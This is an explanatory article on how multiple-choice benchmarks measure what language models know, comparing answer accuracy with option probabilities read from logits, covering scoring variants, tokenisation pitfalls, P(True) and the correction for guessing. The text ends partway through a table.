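# Option probabilities and answer accuracy as measures of what language models know

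## How does a multiple-choice test of a language model work?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of writing to predict how a piece of text continues. Developers and researchers often measure what a model knows by giving it multiple-choice questions. One standard collection, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and computer science. The usual result is answer-only accuracy, the percentage of questions on which the model picked the correct option. Unlike a person taking the test, a language model also produces a number for every option, including the ones it did not pick. Researchers examine these numbers in a method called logit-based probing.

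The two methods look at different points of the same calculation, which is short enough to follow from start to finish.

### From text to a probability for every token

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English a token is roughly a word, but in other languages tokens are smaller. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein, including three for *Energieinhalt*. A capital letter by itself, such as the A or B of a multiple-choice option, is normally a single token, and much of the testing described below depends on this.

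The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the whole sequence through a neural network. At the far end comes one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. This raw score is the logit. It can be any real number, negative ones included, and by itself it means nothing. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

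Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the logit of token *i*, the sum runs over all the tokens under comparison, and τ is a setting called temperature, which can stay at 1 for now. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. At temperature 1, a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

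Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, 0.1 for *your* and −0.5 for *that*. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The program must then pick a token. Greedy choice always takes the most probable one, here *all*. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so *the* comes up in about a third of draws. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a special token that ends the response. If a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a decent model gives high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" has been appended, to "Darwin".

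Temperature controls how random the sampling is, without changing the order of the words by probability. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 increases the differences between them, and dividing by one above 1 reduces them. In the toy example, the probability of *all* rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, where sampling is nearly greedy. It falls to 0.27 at 10, and at 100 the four words are almost equally likely.

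Chatbots mostly sample, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Evaluators often prefer greedy choice because it gives the same output every time. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025), for example, set the temperature to zero for all eight models it tested. But *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that sampling at temperature 1 estimates a model's average performance, whereas a greedy run yields one output per question. The choice between sampling and greedy choice matters for scoring because the letter a model writes can differ from the letter it assigns the highest probability. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, compares the two letters and notes that they can differ only at temperatures above zero.

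### The question, and the kind of model that answers it

In educational testing, the stem of a multiple-choice item poses the question, the key is the one correct option, and the distractors are the incorrect options. *Multiple-Choice Item Distractor Development Using Topic Modeling Approaches* (Shin, Guo and Gierl, 2019) explains that distractors get their name because a good one is plausible enough to attract a student with partial knowledge. Good distractors are scarce, according to an evaluation of four standardized tests that the paper cites. The evaluation counted a distractor as plausible only if it attracted more than 5% of the low-performing students who missed the answer, and it found that only 8% of the items had effective distractors.

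One MMLU question, which Jurafsky and Martin reprint, asks for the output of "a" + "ab" in the programming language Python. The options are (A) Error, (B) aab, (C) ab and (D) a ab. The correct answer is B, because the plus sign joins two strings end to end. Someone who knows this but thinks Python puts a space between the strings might choose D. Someone who thinks Python can add only numbers might choose A. A wrong answer from a person or a model can therefore reflect more or less knowledge of Python.

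An evaluator gives the model a prompt that contains the question and its lettered options and ends with "Answer:". The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as it would for any other text. Whether the option letters are among the most probable tokens depends a good deal on how the developers trained the model.

Jurafsky and Martin divide that training into four stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of instructions with suitable responses, and preference alignment trains it to produce the kind of response that people (or other models) rated higher. Most researchers call the result of these two stages an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind an ordinary chatbot. The last stage rewards the model for correct answers to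 problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, and produces a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

A base model has not been trained to answer questions or requests. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is sensible if the text is a list of requests. Evaluators therefore usually show a base model some solved questions first. Qian and colleagues found five such examples consistently useful across four languages. The examples seem to work mainly by showing the task and the form of an answer. According to Jurafsky and Martin, even examples with incorrect answers can improve results.

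A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens of working before it gives its answer letter, so the probabilities straight after "Answer:" are measured before any of that working exists. Molfese and colleagues therefore say that comparing the letters' probabilities at that point does not work for a model that reasons in free text first. The evaluator has to extract the generated answer from the text instead, using a pattern-matching rule or a second model.

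Another limit is access to the logits. Anyone can read the logits of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters, but the companies behind closed models may release only the text. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher-level mathematics, therefore scores open-weight models by the probability of each option and closed models by the text they generate. This is a reasonable compromise, but a gap between an open and a closed model on that benchmark could come partly from the scoring.

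### Two models with the same mark

Suppose two models answer the Python question. For the letters A to D, Model 1 has logits of 1, 5, 0 and 0, and Model 2 has logits of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The simplest of several ways to get option probabilities is to apply softmax to each model's four logits and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), a study of how the order of a prompt's parts affects models, computes the probability of the correct answer this way.

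| | A | B (key) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, logit | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1, probability | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Model 2, logit | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model 2, probability | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

For Model 1 the sum under the fraction is *e*<sup>1</sup> + *e*<sup>5</sup> + *e*<sup>0</sup> + *e*<sup>0</sup>, or about 153.1, of which B contributes 148.4. That is 0.97. For Model 2 the sum is about 10.96 and B contributes 3.32, so B gets 0.30, not far above the 0.25 that an even split would give it. (The rows miss a total of exactly one because of rounding.)

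Under greedy choice both models answer B. Answer-only accuracy gives each question a 1 if the chosen option matches the key and a 0 if it does not, and averages over the test:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{c}_i = a_i]$$

where *ĉ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's choice on question *i* and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the key. Both models get a 1.

That mark, and therefore accuracy, depends only on which option has the highest logit. It does not reflect the margin (the difference in score between the top two options) or the order of the options below the top one. If Model 1's logit for B drops from 5 to 1.1, the probability of B drops from 0.97 to 0.39, but the mark stays at 1 because B still has the highest logit. Raising Model 2's logit for A from 1.0 to 1.3 lowers the probability of B only from 0.30 to 0.28, but A then has the highest logit, so the mark falls to 0.

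Qian and colleagues observe that when a model's probability for the correct answer rises steadily during training, its accuracy does not improve until that answer becomes the most probable option. In their comparison, the probability of the correct answer was the better measure for small models of two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), while accuracy became increasingly competitive for larger ones. This is roughly what we would expect if a small model early in training resembles Model 2 on most questions.

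Sampling would also distinguish the two models. If they always write one of the four letters, Model 1 answers B in about 97 of every 100 samples at temperature 1, and Model 2 in about 30. An evaluator who sees only answers can therefore recover some of the lost information by asking the question many times, though reading the logits provides it in one pass.

Option probabilities also have limits. In letter scoring, the evaluator labels the options A to D and compares the probabilities of the letters at a single position in the text, usually before the model has written anything. These probabilities don't show whether a reasoning model would have worked out the answer two hundred tokens later. Rescaling them over the four letters also discards the probability the model gave to everything else, so a model that was about to write "I" or "The" can look as if it were choosing among the options.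 Answer-only accuracy does better here, provided the evaluator extracts the generated answer properly, because it records the model's final answer after all the working. It also applies equally to closed models, open models and people.

The figures 0.97 and 0.30 also depend on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, Model 2 gives B a probability of 0.81, and at 10, Model 1 gives it 0.35, although what the models know has not changed. Comparing option probabilities therefore makes sense only at the same temperature, which is 1 by convention. Even then, 0.97 describes only the model's output. We can find out whether such a model is right 97% of the time only by checking its answers to many questions.

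### What it means to say that a model knows

These probabilities are not quite enough to show that Model 1 knows what Python does and Model 2 guessed. Model 1 might give B a probability of 0.97 because of something in the wording of the options, without using the stem. This is plausible because *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question.

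To rule such cases out, we can say that a model knows a fact if it reliably favours the correct answer because of the question's content. "Reliably" means that it still favours that answer when the question is reworded and the options are shuffled. One question in one wording is weak evidence. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model may complete a sentence about Germany's capital with "Berlin" but complete a reworded version with "Hamburg". "Because of the question's content" excludes cases where the model favours an option because it is labelled B or is the longest. An evaluator can test both conditions by changing the prompt and checking how the probabilities change. The definition sets no minimum for how strongly the model must favour the answer, so it allows for degrees of knowledge. Model 2's slight lean towards B would count as a little knowledge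 if it followed the correct answer through every reordering and rewording, but not if it stayed with the letter.

This is one of several definitions of knowledge, and whether a model passes depends on which one is used. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, counts a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly, so both models pass. *Inside-Out* (2025), by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, gives a definition based on whether correct answers rank above incorrect ones. Both models also pass under that definition if it is applied to these four options alone.

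Philosophers have mostly required more than a right answer for knowledge, usually because a right answer can be a lucky guess. Fierro and colleagues adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. The simplest defines knowledge as true belief, and they interpret belief as high confidence in a claim relative to the alternatives. Model 2, at 0.30 against 0.25, would hardly qualify. Their fuller version of this definition also requires the model to believe whatever follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it, which no single test question can establish. Another definition adds a justification, such as a rationale the model can supply. A third requires that the belief come from aiming at the truth. For this one, they cite work that discards facts a model can predict even when crucial parts of the input play no role. The condition about the question's content is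 close to this third definition, but it does not depend on what a model aims at.

Other writers consider different kinds of knowledge. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) attribute "instrumental knowledge" to language models, define it by a set of abilities, and ask separately how closely it resembles people's worldly knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) proposes the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge, on the ground that nobody has a clear account of what kind of knowledge these models might acquire. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge.

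## How are probabilities over the answer options read and compared?

The Python example compared the logits of four letters. An evaluator could instead score the words of each option, or ask the model about one option at a time, which might change the model's answer. The methods differ in what the prompt contains and which text the evaluator scores. We can illustrate them with a school science question from *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing models. The question is what Earth's core mainly consists of, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

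| Method | What the prompt contains | What the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | the question and the four lettered options | A, B, C, D |
| Option-text scoring, options listed | the question and the four options | basalt, iron, magma, quartz |
| Cloze scoring (option-text scoring, options not listed) | the question alone | basalt, iron, magma, quartz |
| P(True) | the question and one proposed answer, such as iron | a label meaning "true" and a label meaning "false" |

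### Letter scoring

The model's choice is the letter with the highest probability at the end of the prompt:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(k \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the whole prompt. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four gives the option probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{P(k \mid x)}{\sum_{j} P(j \mid x)}$$

Suppose the model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.06, 0.30, 0.03 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives option probabilities of 0.15, 0.75, 0.075 and 0.025. Applying softmax to the four logits alone, as in the Python example, gives the same numbers, because the denominator of the full-vocabulary softmax is the same for every letter and cancels in the division. The sum of 0.40, called the option mass, can't be recovered from the option probabilities.

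To name the right letter, a model has to work out the answer and then connect it with its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the example of a prompt that states that corn is yellow and asks what colour corn is, with yellow as option A. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the second step symbol binding. The model can't have learned in training that A means yellow, since the pairing exists only in this prompt. It has to represent the pairing in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text, a point that *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) credits to Feng and Steinhardt.

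Some models are bad at binding letters to answer options. When Robinson and colleagues listed pizza, lollipop and French beans, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the highest probability to A, which stood for pizza. After they reversed the list, so that A stood for French beans, GPT-3 still gave A the highest probability.

Robinson and colleagues measured how consistently a model chooses the same option when the order changes. They presented each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders and took the share of orders that produced the most common choice. A model that follows the content of the options scores 100%, even if it always picks the same wrong one. A model that always answers A scores 25%, because each option is at A in six of the 24 orders. On 100 science questions, GPT-2 stayed close to 25%. Codex and the larger version of InstructGPT scored highest, about twice as high as GPT-3.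 OpenAI made both by training GPT-3 further, Codex on computer code and InstructGPT to follow instructions. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised the scores.

Robinson and colleagues suspect that code teaches binding because programs constantly refer to items by a label or a number. But code alone can't be enough, because GPT-2 did no better after extra training on code. These models are from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current large ones. In 2026, though, Qian and colleagues still preferred cloze scoring for their small base models, which have two billion parameters.

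### Which token is the letter A?

Letter scoring also requires the evaluator to look up the probability of the right token. Gu and colleagues point out that most tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, use different tokens for a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space. After "Answer:" the natural continuation is a space and a letter, so the evaluator should use the probability of " A". If the prompt already ends with a space, the evaluator should use the probability of "A".

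The choice can reverse a result. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the next token:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Without a space | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| With a space | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Both together | 0.40 | 0.50 |

An evaluator would record A as the clear answer from the tokens without a leading space, but B from the tokens with one. Adding the probabilities of the two forms of each letter is valid, because the next token cannot be both, and it puts B narrowly ahead. Evaluators should avoid reading one form for some letters and the other form for the rest.

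In OLMES, Gu and colleagues put a space before each letter in the list of options, so that each letter is the same token in the list as in the answer the model should produce. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2025) found that the handling of spaces changed accuracy by up to 11% and changed the ranking of models (cited in Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Scoring the Wrong Question*).

Evaluators who read only the first token of each option may also find that every option starts with the same token. Guo and colleagues tested seven models, and on two of them, splitting an option into tokens by itself put the same word-boundary marker in front of every option, so an evaluator would read the same probability for all of them. Adding a space to raise the option mass can cause the same problem. When Guo and colleagues added a space before each of the five permitted ratings in a prompt, the option mass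 on one model rose from about 0.00001 to 0.99, but all five ratings then began with the same space token, so the first token's probability could not be used to distinguish them. It is safer to split each option as a continuation of the actual prompt and check that the first tokens differ.

### Scoring the words of an option

Most options are longer than one token, and then the evaluator needs the probability of a sequence. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the procedure. The evaluator attaches the option to the prompt and runs the model on the combined text. The network produces a distribution over the next token at every position, so one run gives the probability of each token of the option, given the prompt and the option's earlier tokens. Multiplying these gives the probability that the model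 would write exactly this option next. Programs add logarithms instead, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to store accurately:

$$\ell_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log P(a_{i,j} \mid x, a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,j-1})$$

Here *a<sub>i,j</sub>* is token *j* of option *i*, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens in that option. A log-probability is zero for an event that is certain to happen and negative for any other, so the option with the score closest to zero is selected.

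Scoring the text of four options takes up to four runs of the model, whereas scoring their letters takes one. A one-token option needs no extra run. If "iron" is a single token, the run for "basalt" already gives its probability, because that run produces the distribution over the next token after "Answer:".

In cloze scoring the model never sees the alternatives, so the prompt looks more like the ordinary text of pretraining and there is nothing to bind. But some questions then make no sense. "None of the above" has no meaning without the options above it, as Gu and colleagues observe. (Listing the options doesn't guarantee success here either. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against "none of the above" as a lettered option.)

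An evaluator can also list the options in the prompt but score the probability of each option's words, so that the model can compare the options without having to produce a letter. Qian and colleagues list them without letters for this purpose. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a version with letters, in which the evaluator scores the words "bottlenose dolphin" even though the prompt labels that option (B).

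Robinson and colleagues object that option-text scoring mixes the probability of a sentence with the probability that it is the correct answer. If the question asks which of four quotations comes from *Macbeth*, Shakespeare's line may get the lowest score because few people write like that. Evaluators have adjusted the scores to try to correct for this and for differences in option length.

### Adjusting for length and for common wording

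There are three main ways to turn the log-probability of an option into a score:

$$s_i^{\text{sum}} = \ell_i \qquad s_i^{\text{mean}} = \frac{\ell_i}{m_i} \qquad s_i^{\text{ratio}} = \ell_i - \log P(a_i \mid u)$$

The sum is the log-probability as it stands. The mean divides it by the number of tokens. The ratio compares the option's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral text *u*, such as "Answer:" with no question before it. (Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities. The log of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI.) Whichever score the evaluator uses, softmax rescales it over the options:

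$$q_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

For example, a short option might have two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and a long option might have five tokens, each with a probability of 0.7. Without the question, the short option has a probability of 0.20 and the long one 0.01.

| | Short option | Long option | Winner | Long option after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole text | 0.25 | 0.168 | | |
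| Summed log-probability | −1.39 | −1.78 | short | 0.40 |
| Mean log-probability per token | −0.69 | −0.36 | long | 0.58 |
| Ratio to probability without the question | 1.25 | 16.8 | long | 0.93 |

The model's output is the same in every row, yet the long option ends up with 0.40, 0.58 or 0.93.

Of the three scores, only the sum corresponds to something the model might do, which is to write that exact text. It penalises length, since each further token can only lower it. The mean removes this penalty, but adding predictable tokens can raise it. If the short option had a third token with a probability of 0.99, its average per token (the geometric mean) would rise from 0.50 to 0.63, although that token adds almost no information. The ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of an option. The question makes the short option only slightly more likely, and the long option about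 17 times more likely.

The ratio depends heavily on its denominator, the estimate of the option's probability without the question. If that estimate were 0.14 instead of 0.01 for the long option, its ratio would be 1.2 and the short option would have the higher ratio. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) found in *Surface Form Competition* that estimates of an option's probability with no context varied wildly, because developers do not train models to produce loose fragments of text. They therefore estimate the probability after a neutral text that suits the task, which for questions about causes is the word "because".

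Qian and colleagues warn that only the unadjusted scores yield true probabilities of the model, and that with the ratio the "probability" of an answer can exceed 1, as it does for both options in the table. Rescaling makes the numbers sum to one but does not make them the model's probabilities, so the 0.58 is only a share of the total score. Even the 0.40 is the probability of the long option only if we assume that the model writes one of these two texts word for word.

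Per-token means are also hard to compare across models. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) explains that two models could assign the same log-probability to every text and still get different means, because their tokenisers split the text into different numbers of tokens. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids this, but it also brings the options' scores very close together. If the short option has 10 characters and the long one 25, their scores are −0.139 and −0.071, and the option probabilities are 0.48 and 0.52. Dividing log-probabilities by a large number flattens the option probabilities, as a high temperature does, so character-normalised scores are a poor measure of how strongly a model prefers an option.

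Does the choice matter on real tests? Holtzman and colleagues ran the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on a range of datasets without solved examples. These are its accuracies in per cent on three of them:

| | Sum | Mean per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

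Each score does best on one dataset, by a wide margin in two cases. Holtzman and colleagues offer explanations that fit the datasets. The wrong continuations in HellaSwag were written by a language model and are on topic but odd even when read alone, so a score that discounts how natural an option sounds loses useful evidence. Many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which the sum favours. Across datasets, the ratio did best most often, ranking first or tied for first on at least 62% of them for every model size.

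They also suggest that the mean works as well as it does because common tokenisers produce tokens that are roughly equally frequent, so the number of tokens in a phrase is a rough measure of how rare it is. Dividing by that number therefore makes part of the ratio's correction for rarity, without the extra runs.

Gu and colleagues later compared four adjustments on 15 base models and found a similar pattern. Dividing by the number of characters was best for all 15 on HellaSwag, and the ratio was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA. OLMES therefore fixes one adjustment for each dataset, which generally loses very little accuracy compared with picking the best one for each model. This seems the right approach, because the evaluator makes the choice before seeing a new model's results. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) instead calculates results with three adjustments and reports the highest.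 That procedure uses the answer key to select the scoring rule, so it somewhat overstates the models' accuracy.

Evaluators have not settled on one rule for length adjustment. In 2026, Luo and colleagues used the plain sum, while *LUMOS* (2026) reports the geometric mean of the correct answer's token probabilities alongside accuracy. Qian and colleagues show how much such choices can affect model rankings. They scored six Norwegian models under two reasonable-looking setups, which ranked the models in largely opposite orders. The setups differed in several ways, including whether they used answer letters or a cloze format, so we can't attribute the reversal to length adjustment alone.

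### Surface form competition

The ratio was meant to solve a problem unrelated to length, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. Different wordings of the same answer split its probability between them. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". The sensible choice is "whirlpool bath", but a model scoring the words of an option spreads its probability over every possible text. Much of it goes to "bathtub", a good answer that is not on the list, so "whirlpool bath" can score below "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scored "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

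*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) turns the idea into a formula. If *G<sub>i</sub>* is the set of all wordings of option *i*, including the listed wording *a<sub>i</sub>*, the amount of competition is:

$$\text{SFC} = \sum_i \left( P(G_i \mid x) - P(a_i \mid x) \right)$$

An evaluator can't calculate this directly because nobody can list every wording of an answer, but the unlisted wordings can't have more total probability than the model gives to everything outside the options. If "puddle" leads "whirlpool bath" by 0.2 and only 0.1 lies outside the options, competition did not cause the error, because adding all of that 0.1 to "whirlpool bath" would still leave it behind. Putting more probability on the listed options does not always make a model more accurate, as the paper's title states.

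Holtzman and colleagues used COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, to test whether competition explains the weakness of the plain sum. One question asks for the continuation of "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". They reversed it so that the model scored the same words, "the bar closed", after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Because the scored text is always the same, different wordings of an option don't compete for probability. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to about −20, which made the option roughly 55 times less probable. In the reversed version, the log-probability was about −12 with either wording.

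That example is convincing, but the overall results are less so. All the scores gave identical accuracy on the reversed questions, but they had to, because both options now end in the same words, so dividing by length or by the probability without the question changes both scores equally. The match is therefore not evidence, as Holtzman and colleagues take it to be, that competition had caused the differences. Removing competition should also have improved the plain sum, which is a better test. Across eight sizes of model, the plain sum improved in four, got worse in three and stayed the same in one. For the largest GPT-3 it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the ratio had reached 89.2% on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the ratio's advantage there to the more natural phrasing of the original questions, which is possible. These figures don't establish that competition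 between wordings, though real, accounts for most of the ratio's advantage.

Letter scoring largely avoids the problem because there are few ways to write B, though the tokens "B" and " B" still compete on a small scale.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed a method that judges one answer at a time. The prompt states a question, such as who the first president of the United States was, and a proposed answer, such as George Washington. It then asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The evaluator reads the probabilities of the two labels:

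$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{(A)} \mid x, a)}{P(\text{(A)} \mid x, a) + P(\text{(B)} \mid x, a)}$$

Here *a* is the proposed answer. Despite its name, P(True) is the probability of the label (A), not of the word "True". It is therefore letter scoring with two options and needs the same care about binding and tokens.

Guo and colleagues found that the software library lm-polygraph uses a prompt with the labels (A) and (B) but by default reads the probability of the word "True". They tested it on 500 trivia questions with three Qwen3 models, where "True" and "False" together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability. They then measured how often a correct answer got a higher score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. The default score reached 0.473, slightly worse than chance. When they started the model's reply with "The possible answer is (" and compared A with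 B, the figure rose to 0.868. Dividing the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False" gave 0.860, so the tiny probabilities did contain useful information, which the default score lost by leaving out this division.

An evaluator can apply P(True) to the options of a test or to answers the model wrote itself, and Kadavath and colleagues did both. For the options, they took the correct one and a random incorrect one from each question and asked the model about each separately. For the model's own answers, they had it answer without seeing any options and then asked it whether the answer was true. Judging its own answers was harder for the model, and without solved examples P(True) was often close to 0.5 whatever the answer. One reason they suggest is that a model tends to write answers it already finds plausible. The model did better when it saw five of its own attempts at the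 question before judging one of them, especially when the answers were short.

On a four-option question the evaluator asks four times, and the results need not sum to one. A model might give 0.9 to both iron and magma, or 0.1 to all four options. Dividing each by the total makes them comparable with the other option probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{P(\text{True} \mid a_i)}{\sum_j P(\text{True} \mid a_j)}$$

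Rescaling the values to sum to 1 turns both four values of 0.9 and four values of 0.1 into 0.25 each, so the original values are worth keeping. They can show whether a model treats every option as plausible or every option as implausible. Letter scoring and cloze scoring cannot show this after rescaling.

### How the practice arose

Researchers were already reading answer probabilities before they started giving language models multiple-choice tests. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ____", and ranked the correct word against about 21,000 others by probability. Their test, LAMA, had no distractors and accepted only one-token answers. The researchers defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap correctly. Since another wording of the sentence sometimes worked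 better, they regarded their results as a lower bound on what the models knew.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to multiple-choice questions with GPT-3, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave the model every task purely as text, with no further training, so it had no separate component trained to choose among options. Instead, they compared the probabilities of the options' words, using the plain sum or the mean per token for most datasets and the ratio for ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE (a set of English exams).

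*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU later the same year. It reports that students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for professional exams. MMLU's lettered format became so familiar that Biderman and colleagues call any prompt of this kind "MMLU-style". The shift to this format was gradual, and in 2022 Robinson and colleagues still described cloze scoring as nearly universal.

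Shared software then made these methods routine. Biderman and colleagues develop the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that runs many benchmarks on many models. One of its basic operations is to calculate the log-probability of a given text after a given prompt. Where applicable, it reports accuracy both with the total log-probability and with that total divided by the text's length in bytes. However, they also describe a comparison of three programs for running MMLU, including their own, in which the scores differed widely and even the ranking of the models changed.

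### Why evaluators still use it

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) makes the case for comparing options by their mean log-probability per token. Professors wrote its 1,500 questions for the dataset, each with three options, and it uses the harness to score open-weight models this way. The scoring needs some adjustment for length because an option like "(0,0)" may appear alongside a longer one like "no stationary points".

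The first reason it gives is that nobody has to parse an answer. A model may write the right letter and still get no mark because the extraction rule misses it. The paper runs this risk with closed models, which have to reply in a fixed format and are marked wrong if they use any other. This is the strongest of its reasons, although the evaluator must then make decisions about tokens and length instead of parsing.

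It also argues that log-probabilities are deterministic, whereas generated answers depend on sampling. But greedy choice is also deterministic, and the benchmark uses it for closed models for this reason.

Its third argument is that the order of the options affects log-probabilities less than it affects generated answers. This is true of cloze scoring, where the prompt doesn't list the options, but not always of letter scoring, as GPT-3's answers about pizza and French beans show.

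Robinson and colleagues give a further reason, the amount of computation needed. Letter scoring takes one run of the model per question. Option-text scoring takes one run per option, or two if the ratio is used, so a question with four options takes at most eight. A reasoning model may need hundreds of runs to reach its answer. That difference can determine which method a developer chooses when testing dozens of versions of a model on thousands of questions during training.

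## How much of an accuracy score can come without knowledge?

A model that picks letters at random on a four-option test will score about 25%. A model that scores 70% may therefore have known fewer than 70% of the answers. Educational testing has a simple formula for estimating how many it knew.

### The correction for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and always gets those right. On the rest it picks at random among *n* options, so it gets one in *n* of them right. Its accuracy *A* is then:

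$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

Solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

$$k = \frac{nA - 1}{n - 1}$$

If a model scores 70% on four-option questions, *k* is (2.8 − 1)/3, or 60%. On a 100-question test, the model knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40. Ten of those guesses are right, so one in seven of its correct answers is a lucky guess.

Counting the wrong answers gives the same result. If every wrong answer is a failed guess, four-option questions produce an average of one lucky guess for every three failed ones. The evaluator can subtract a third of a point for each wrong answer, which again gives 70 − 30/3 = 60. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring rules for language models, includes this rule under the name negative marking. For questions with *n* options, a penalty of 1/(*n* − 1) per wrong answer makes a random guess worth zero on average.

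The result of a single test can differ from the average. With 40 guesses, usually between 5 and 15 will be correct, so the estimate of *k* could range from about 53% to 67%. On a test of 10,000 questions, the estimate would usually be within one percentage point of 60%.

The correction matters most for low scores. It lowers 95% only to 93%, but it lowers 40% to 20% and 30% to 7%. It doesn't change the ranking of models that answer every question on the same test, because a higher accuracy always gives a higher *k*, but it widens the gaps between them. For example, scores of 70% and 85% become 60% and 80%.

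### Where the correction fails

The formula leaves out partial knowledge, because it counts every question as one the model either knows or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, and guesses between the other two, scores 50% on average. The formula then gives a *k* of 33%, although the model knows something about every question and no answer outright.

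Misconceptions cause an error in the other direction. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100, guesses 20 and holds false beliefs about the other 20, such as that Python puts a space between joined strings. It scores 65%, but the formula gives 53% because it counts the 20 confident errors as unlucky guesses. If a model scores 10%, the formula gives −20%, which can't be a share of questions. A score that low suggests tempting distractors or mistakes in the answer key.

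Guesses can also favour some options. A model that answers C whenever it doesn't know gets a quarter of those questions right if C is correct on a quarter of them. But if C is correct on 40% of them, a model that knows 60% of the answers will score 76%, and the formula will give 68%. The formula also overestimates knowledge if a model guesses the longest option on a test whose writers tend to make the correct option the longest.

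We can allow for all of this by replacing 1/*n* with *g*, the share of unknown questions that the model nevertheless gets right:

$$A = k + (1-k)\,g$$

An accuracy of 70% is then compatible with very different amounts of knowledge:

| Success rate on unknown questions (*g*) | Share of answers known (*k*) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 67% |
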